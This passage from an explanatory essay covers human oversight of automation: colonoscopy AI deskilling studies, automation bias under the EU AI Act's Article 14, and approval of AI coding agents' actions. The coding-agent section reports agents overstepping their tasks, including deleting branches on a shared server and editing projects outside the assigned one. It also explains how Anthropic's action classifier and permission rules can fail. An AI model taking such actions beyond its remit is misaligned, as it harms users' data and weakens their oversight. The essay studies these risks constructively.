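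Counts of reported crashes also cannot show which company's limits and alerts work best. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 incidents that carmakers reported to NHTSA. But Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes.

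## AI-assisted colonoscopy: judging the aid and working without it

In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, the doctor steers the scope and the AI only marks places on the screen that look like polyps, whereas a car with driver assistance steers while the driver watches. The doctor has to judge each mark and also find whatever the software misses. In 2025, researchers reported that experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths without AI after they began using it routinely than they had before. The study is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that relying on AI deskilled the doctors, as many readers concluded, because several other things could have caused the decline.

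### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the lining of the large bowel with a flexible camera, mostly while withdrawing it. One aim is to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. However, finding one of a patient's four adenomas raises the rate as much as finding all four.

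Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

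Nineteen endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the 1,443 examinations. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues also reported an *odds ratio* that allows for differences between the two groups of patients. Before adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 226 to 569 (about 0.40) before AI and 145 to 503 (about 0.29) afterwards, a ratio of 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, gave a ratio of 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Applied to the earlier detection rate of 28.4 per cent, that ratio corresponds to a new rate of about 21.5 per cent.

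The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and they found six cancers before AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection, but the study does not show that the doctors missed any cancers.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed around December 2021 could have lowered the detection rate. A randomised trial would have assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it during the same months, so the season, the patients and the workload would have affected both groups alike.

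One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed capacity for diagnostic examinations, the kind in the study, and their number rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been no busier overall, since they were no longer doing screening examinations. But the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check whether anyone was hurrying.

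The centres also took more patients from the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients. Age could explain some of the fall in detection, because the doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. But the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole fall, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. A change in the reasons for examination is harder to rule out, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

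Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also questions how the centres chose which patients to examine without AI. The centres' trial assigned patients to AI or no AI by date, but the published account does not make clear whether this applied to everyone in the later group. If staff could choose, they might have scheduled different kinds of patients for the days without AI.

In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues explain this differently from their critics, and the data fit either explanation. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If AI adds about 8 points, a rate of 25.3 per cent suggests that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were less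 thorough whether the software was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them may have done worse than usual without AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 male endoscopists, a change that could be due to chance, and from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women. Those five did about a quarter of the later examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. With so few doctors, the difference may have nothing to do with sex. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why the average across all four fell.

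The fall in detection is probably real, but the data don't establish its cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

### A lost skill or a borrowed habit

Budzyń and colleagues think that people who are used to an aid become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which could explain how AI caused the fall, if it did. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) infer from the same experiment that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

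In a reply with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term *skill reallocation*. If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish results don't show a benefit from this shift, but the study did not measure most of the tasks the doctors could have turned to.

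Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade fits this case poorly. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Three months of partial AI use is unlikely to destroy an ability built up over decades. More plausibly, they developed a way of looking that suited the software and kept using it when the software was off. They would then have been applying a routine of their own in the wrong situation. Letting the eyes rest until a mark appears may work tolerably with AI, but it can't work without AI because there are no marks to wait for.

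The distinction matters for the remedy because a habit of this kind should weaken soon after the AI is gone, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Both replies recommend regular AI-off sessions, and van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately. But the Polish doctors already had AI-off days, and their detection without AI still fell. If AI caused the drop, AI-off sessions are not enough, at least when they don't include feedback on how doctors search.

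### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

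| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the group's seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

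This result conflicts with the Polish study less than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). With a starting rate of 28.3 per cent, that is consistent with a final rate between about 23 and 31 per cent, so a loss of 5 percentage points is possible. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about two years after they joined, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

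The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. A carried-over habit would probably fade this way, but a fall that AI never caused would produce the same pattern.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the study improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. As with the Norwegian beginners, the doctors who improved over the three years may have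 done so for reasons other than AI.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal but noted that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly claimed that the loss in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced, so it provides no evidence about beginners.

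In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of endoscopists who had trained as beginners with or without AI. They reported better quality measures for those who had trained with it. They studied only six doctors and used existing records, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

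The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on doctors' skills after exposure to AI, and treats it as an early signal. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but they provide little evidence about a temporary loss in doctors who alternate between working with and without AI.

### A study that could decide the matter

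Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design controls for differences between doctors, but if AI has a lasting effect on how doctors search, those who start with it will carry that effect into their period without it.

A safer design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, and then have everyone work without it. To distinguish a habit from a lost skill, researchers would measure unaided detection on AI-off days during the months with AI, just after the AI is removed, and some months later. They would also record colonoscope withdrawal time, workload and the reason for each examination.

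Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If every examination were independent, it would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But examinations by the same doctor resemble each other. If 2 per cent of the variation lies between doctors and each doctor does 50 examinations, the number needed roughly doubles, which means about 33 doctors in each group. The Polish and Norwegian studies had 32 doctors between them.

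Measuring the detection rate alone would not be enough. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found about twice as many invasive cancers in the group examined without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, too large for the software to make much difference. He thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer. A decisive study would therefore also count advanced growths and *serrated lesions*, which look different from ordinary adenomas and which the Polish study left out. It would also follow patients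 for years to see who develops cancer.

Even proof that using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it would not by itself be a reason to abandon AI. Suppose that doctors who never use AI find adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations, and that doctors who do use it find them in 22.4 per cent when it is off. If AI adds 8 points to the original rate when it is on, making 36.4 per cent, then by the expected-cost rule for choosing automation it improves detection overall if it is on in more than 43 per cent of examinations. If it adds 8 points only to the reduced rate, making 30.4 per cent, it has to be on in more than 75 per cent. A hospital that uses AI in every room might therefore raise its overall detection rate, while one that uses it in half of its rooms might lower it.

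### When the software is wrong

Deskilling affects doctors when they work without the aid, whereas automation bias can lead doctors who are using the aid to accept a wrong suggestion.

Doctors are better placed to catch polyp-detection software's false marks than its missed polyps. When the software marks normal tissue, the doctor can look more closely at the spot, but when it misses a polyp, no mark prompts the doctor to look. Accepting a false mark is automation bias, while failing to search because there is no mark is closer to complacency.

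There is some evidence of both. Levartovsky and Kopylov report that in the eye-movement experiment, AI made endoscopists more likely to mistake normal tissue for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI to help. Budzyń and colleagues describe such experiments as early-stage work that needs confirmation in real clinics.

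The Norwegian results suggest that experience affects how much doctors benefit from the software. The less experienced group's detection rose by 7.6 points with AI, while the experienced group's did not rise. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such tools, and some participants found the software's sound signal disturbing. Doctors who gain more from correct marks may also be more easily misled by wrong ones, but the trial cannot show this because it did not separate the effects of correct and wrong marks.

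To separate them, researchers have to deliberately give doctors some wrong advice and compare their answers with those they give unaided. In an invented example, doctors judge 100 images, and the AI is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Without AI, the doctors get 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right, a total of 80. With AI, they get 74 and 10 right, a total of 84. Overall accuracy improves, although the AI's wrong advice leads the doctors to give 6 fewer correct answers on the 20 images it misjudges.

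Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often it errs. In this example, correct advice prevents an error in 12.5 per cent of cases, and wrong advice causes one in 30 per cent. The AI therefore helps if it is wrong in fewer than about 29 per cent of cases. An experiment with many planted errors can show how strongly doctors defer to the AI, but it will exaggerate the harm from software that is rarely wrong.

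### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

European law relies on people to catch such errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

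These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date applies to polyp-detection software that counts as high-risk.

An endoscopist can easily disregard a mark or switch the software off, but it is harder to show that the endoscopist is aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can call a decision biased only if one knows what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, a system's developer and the employer using it may disagree about what is fair. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. Colonoscopy seems easier, because a laboratory can establish whether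 a growth was an adenoma. But the laboratory can test only what the doctor removed, so it cannot identify a polyp that both the doctor and the software missed.

The right to disregard the software is also only as useful as the doctor's own judgement. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse at searching unaided, it makes them worse at overseeing the software too. A doctor who distrusts the software and turns it off halfway through an examination is then in the same position as the Polish doctors on the days they worked without AI.

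### Testing oversight on 1,411 professionals

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a person who can correct an AI system will do so. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

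The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional could earn. Some professionals worked alone, while others received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

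The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Even when either AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The generic AI still changed the outcome. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. A weak influence can do this if it always pushes in the same direction. If the AI prefers the man in 80 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and people follow it 55 per cent of the time, they will choose 53 men and 47 women, even with no preference of their own.

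In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. If they are right, warning people against relying too much on AI addresses the wrong problem. The participants overrode the AI often, but not selectively. If 20 of 100 recommendations are discriminatory and an overseer overrides 45 per cent of all recommendations at random, on average she stops 9 of the 20 and overturns 36 of the 80 sound ones.

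By the researchers' calculation, participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Bankers with the generic AI were repaid 109.8 points on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid an average of 119.8. This probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants and did not test it on new ones. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn that the AI was better than they were, and it was reasonable for them to distrust an unfamiliar system.

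The experiment applies more to hiring and lending than to medicine, because a recruiter cannot inspect an applicant's future performance the way an endoscopist can inspect tissue the AI has marked. The participants also had only a few euros at stake. But their own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, which suggests that an overseer can add a bias as well as remove one.

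In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the results of person and AI together instead of testing the AI alone. For a hospital, this would mean recording each doctor's detection rate with the software on and off. The hospital would also need to arrange an occasional second examination or video review, since doctors otherwise get no feedback on the polyps they miss.

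## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent acts directly on a computer, so its user has to decide which actions to allow, often many times an hour. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported that paid testers had stopped only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. The study is good evidence that people click through approval requests, but weaker evidence of how well programmers protect their own projects.

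### Five ways to grant permission

A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. If asked to fix a failing login test, it might search the project, edit two files, run the test, read the error message and edit again, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most steps are harmless, but a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such effects may never appear in the finished code, so a programmer who reviews only the code can miss them.

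Users can choose among several arrangements, and many combine them:

| Choice | What happens | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent waits for permission before each command or edit | Their own reading of each request |
| Approve a plan | The agent describes its approach and starts once the user accepts | The agent, to keep to the plan and carry it out safely |
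| Write standing permissions | Actions that match a rule go ahead without a request | Their own earlier judgement |
| Let an automated check decide | A second model allows or blocks each action | The check, including its guess at what the user wants |
| Remove the checks | Every action goes ahead | The agent alone |

The rows describe what users rely on if they do the checking expected of them. A user who approves each action without reading it relies on the agent alone, as in the last row, but spends more time because each action still needs a click.

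Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one automated check. The agent can read files without this check, and can also edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent.

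### Permissions that outlast the situation

Suppose a developer is tired of approving test runs and allows every command that begins with "python". At the time, the only Python programs in the project are the tests. A month later, a colleague adds a script that empties the customer database. The rule allows the agent to run this script without approval, although the developer never considered such a case when she set the rule. As with cruise control on the exit road, nothing prompted her to reconsider her choice when the situation changed.

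Broad rules of this kind are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5 per cent had a rule allowing any command and another 43 per cent had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule practically equivalent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains why with the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

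These broad rules have no effect while Anthropic's automated check is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. This can lead to a mode error. A developer about to work on a live database might switch from the automated check to manual approval so that she sees every command. Her old rule would then let Python programs run without the automated check or a request for her approval.

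A permission can also be too broad from the start. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed but the task did not call for.

Rules about consequences might stay useful longer than rules about commands, because "never delete anything" covers scripts that nobody has written yet. Yan (2026) tested rules of this kind in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action themselves. In the second group, a model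 allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things, and reading private data.

The group with rules blocked 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent for the group asked to approve each action and 54 per cent for the group with the model. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Perhaps they assumed that a request reaching them had already passed some test. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules. Some participants may have wanted the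 extra help, since almost everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

Anthropic's own experiment used a less familiar kind of request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

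The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers' review would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so reviewers like these would add little to the check. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Every tester could intervene in the way Article 14 requires, but most did not.

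Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check blocked the same share throughout. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. It also resembles the complacency of people in flight simulations whose automation had been constantly reliable. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous request at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the beginning.

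Fatigue can explain at most a small part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. If all the testers had kept stopping dangerous commands at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Most of the problem would remain even with a break every half hour.

### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions, up from 93 per cent in its earlier article, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone cannot show this, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and that two users each approve 97 per cent of the total. A careful user could reject all 10 dangerous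 requests and 290 others that are clumsy or unnecessary, while a careless user who rejects 300 at random would stop an average of only 0.3 dangerous ones.

The contrast with plans is more informative, since the same users may be reviewing both, but several things besides attention could produce it:

- **More plans need changing.** A plan can be safe and still take an approach the user dislikes. Rejecting it may be just a way of asking for a revision.
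- **A plan is worth more effort.** Five minutes spent on a plan may save an hour of misdirected work, while most single commands take seconds and do no harm.
- **Plans are easier to judge.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that requests show commands and not what those commands will do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common requests, a raw command on a single line, also give the least information.
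- **The users may differ.** People who ask for a plan probably intend to review it.

Commands are hard to read, which also helps to explain why the testers did badly even when fresh. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching ones, more than four times the testers' rate. They read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the requests they reviewed were overreaching, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The experiments differ in too many other ways to separate the effect of clear wording from that of frequent practice, but neither wording nor practice depends on how conscientious the reviewer is.

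Programmers' accounts suggest that they watch whether an agent is doing what they asked more closely than whether its actions are safe. Of the 203 programmers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65 per cent said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task and 51 per cent when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned risky or destructive commands, although some may never have seen one. Reviewing an agent's plan suits the first two problems but is less useful against a dangerous step in a good plan.

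An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows how such a step can arise. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. A user who approved the command without reading it could have assumed that it applied only to copies on her own machine, although it named the shared server.

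A compromise is for the agent to pause for approval only at certain points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of programmers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Fewer requests would leave programmers more time to consider each one, provided the agent can recognise when to ask.

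### From paid testers to real projects

The testers had little reason to protect the environment they worked in. It contained none of their own code, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a project made for a study mattered. They were also paid to complete a task, so each refusal may have looked like a delay. Programmers working on their own files might read more carefully, and would know which files are hard to replace. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore probably too low for owners who are paying attention, though nobody has measured by how much.

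Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and longer uninterrupted sessions make its models more useful to customers, so the choice of test commands deserves a close look. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which probably suited a classifier with more than twenty written rules about danger. An earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

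A fair comparison also requires the rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The study's announcement does not give this rate for the testers or the check. The earlier figure of 0.4 per cent suggests that the check was not blocking nearly everything, but that figure comes from different commands.

None of this is likely to reverse the result for people who click as the testers did. The testers let through about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check about 11 per cent, so an agent under the check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to go ahead. The software blogger Simon Willison draws attention to the 11 per cent that would still get through. For someone who carefully examines each request, the check could be less safe than approving commands manually, and Anthropic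 said much the same of the earlier version. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because the users had chosen the mode themselves.

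Interviews with the company's customers show how that choice could distort the comparison. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto said he used the automated check for most work but went back to verifying each action when a session touched live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when manual review is the safer method, because they involve riskier work.

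Counting only flagged sessions can also distort the comparison between modes. In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode. If the safety systems flag 476 of the manual sessions, including all 30 harmful ones, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 1,250 of the automated sessions, again including all 30, perhaps because each blocked command attracts attention, the share is 2.4 per cent. The real numbers may be very different, but the published percentages don't rule this out. Randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and counting harm across all their sessions would show whether the modes differ in how often they cause harm.

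### How programmers review when nobody is testing them

Independent studies from 2026 support the general picture, though they rely mainly on programmers' self-reports. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of only 16 people, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

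Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. A tool that learned from a tired user's clicks would turn them into a standing permission, and the user would no longer get requests they could refuse.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. This second difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which could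 affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. The survey cannot show that any of these approvals were wrong, since a developer working in an isolated environment may have good reason not to review actions closely.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less, and did not make up for it with other safeguards. How much autonomy they gave depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2 per cent. The operators of the simulated pasteuriser similarly differed in their general leaning towards automation.

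Experienced users may rely on interrupting the agent instead of approving its actions. In a study reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. According to The Decoder, new users let every action go ahead automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

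The figures fit that account, but they do not show that experienced users watch more closely. An agent that needs no approval can do more in a turn, which gives the user more to object to. If experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as many actions, a rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns interrupted leaves the number of interruptions per action unchanged. Users who review each action by hand also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request.

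In the real sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent at a similar rate, in between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, and this rate stayed stable over time. They objected to the agent's output far more often, after about 46 per cent of their prompts, so they were evidently not passive. But much of this correction comes after the agent has responded, when code can still be improved but a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

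### When the check hands the decision back

When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface for requesting approval, it stops instead.

Three blocks in a row could mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the check has misclassified a legitimate task. False alarms are rare, but one makes another more likely if the agent tries a similar action. Scattered mistakes can also add up to the limit of twenty blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would produce about twenty. The check stops in either case, so the user has to work out which explanation is right.

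The user may be badly placed to do so. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually had three or four sessions open at once and checked them only when needed. One of his agents ran from ten at night until five in the morning. Someone returning to such a session has to reconstruct hours of work before judging the next command. Bainbridge's argument applies here too, because the user has neither practised reviewing nor followed the process. By contrast, the drone operators who did well after returning to manual control had been supervising their aircraft throughout.

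Handovers will also be rare, which gives users little practice. At Gusto, only about 10 per cent of recent sessions contained a block. Once manual approval returns, most requests are likely to be ordinary again, which puts the user back in the position of the testers. But unlike a car or plane, an agent can usually wait, so taking an hour to read the history need only delay the work.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that people's time would be better spent clarifying what they have authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows best what she meant, so an approval request could include the question "Do you want to overwrite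 the shared history, which others may be using?" Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that requests show whether an action can be reversed, and that software distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. Nobody has yet shown that people would keep paying attention to such questions after answering dozens of them.

### Learning enough to check the work

Judging an agent's work also takes skill, and people who learn programming with AI may acquire less of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this at Anthropic. The participants were 52 mostly junior engineers, according to InfoQ (2026), and all were new to Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz.

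Participants with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to checking an agent's work. Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so the better scores may partly reflect stronger or more curious programmers.

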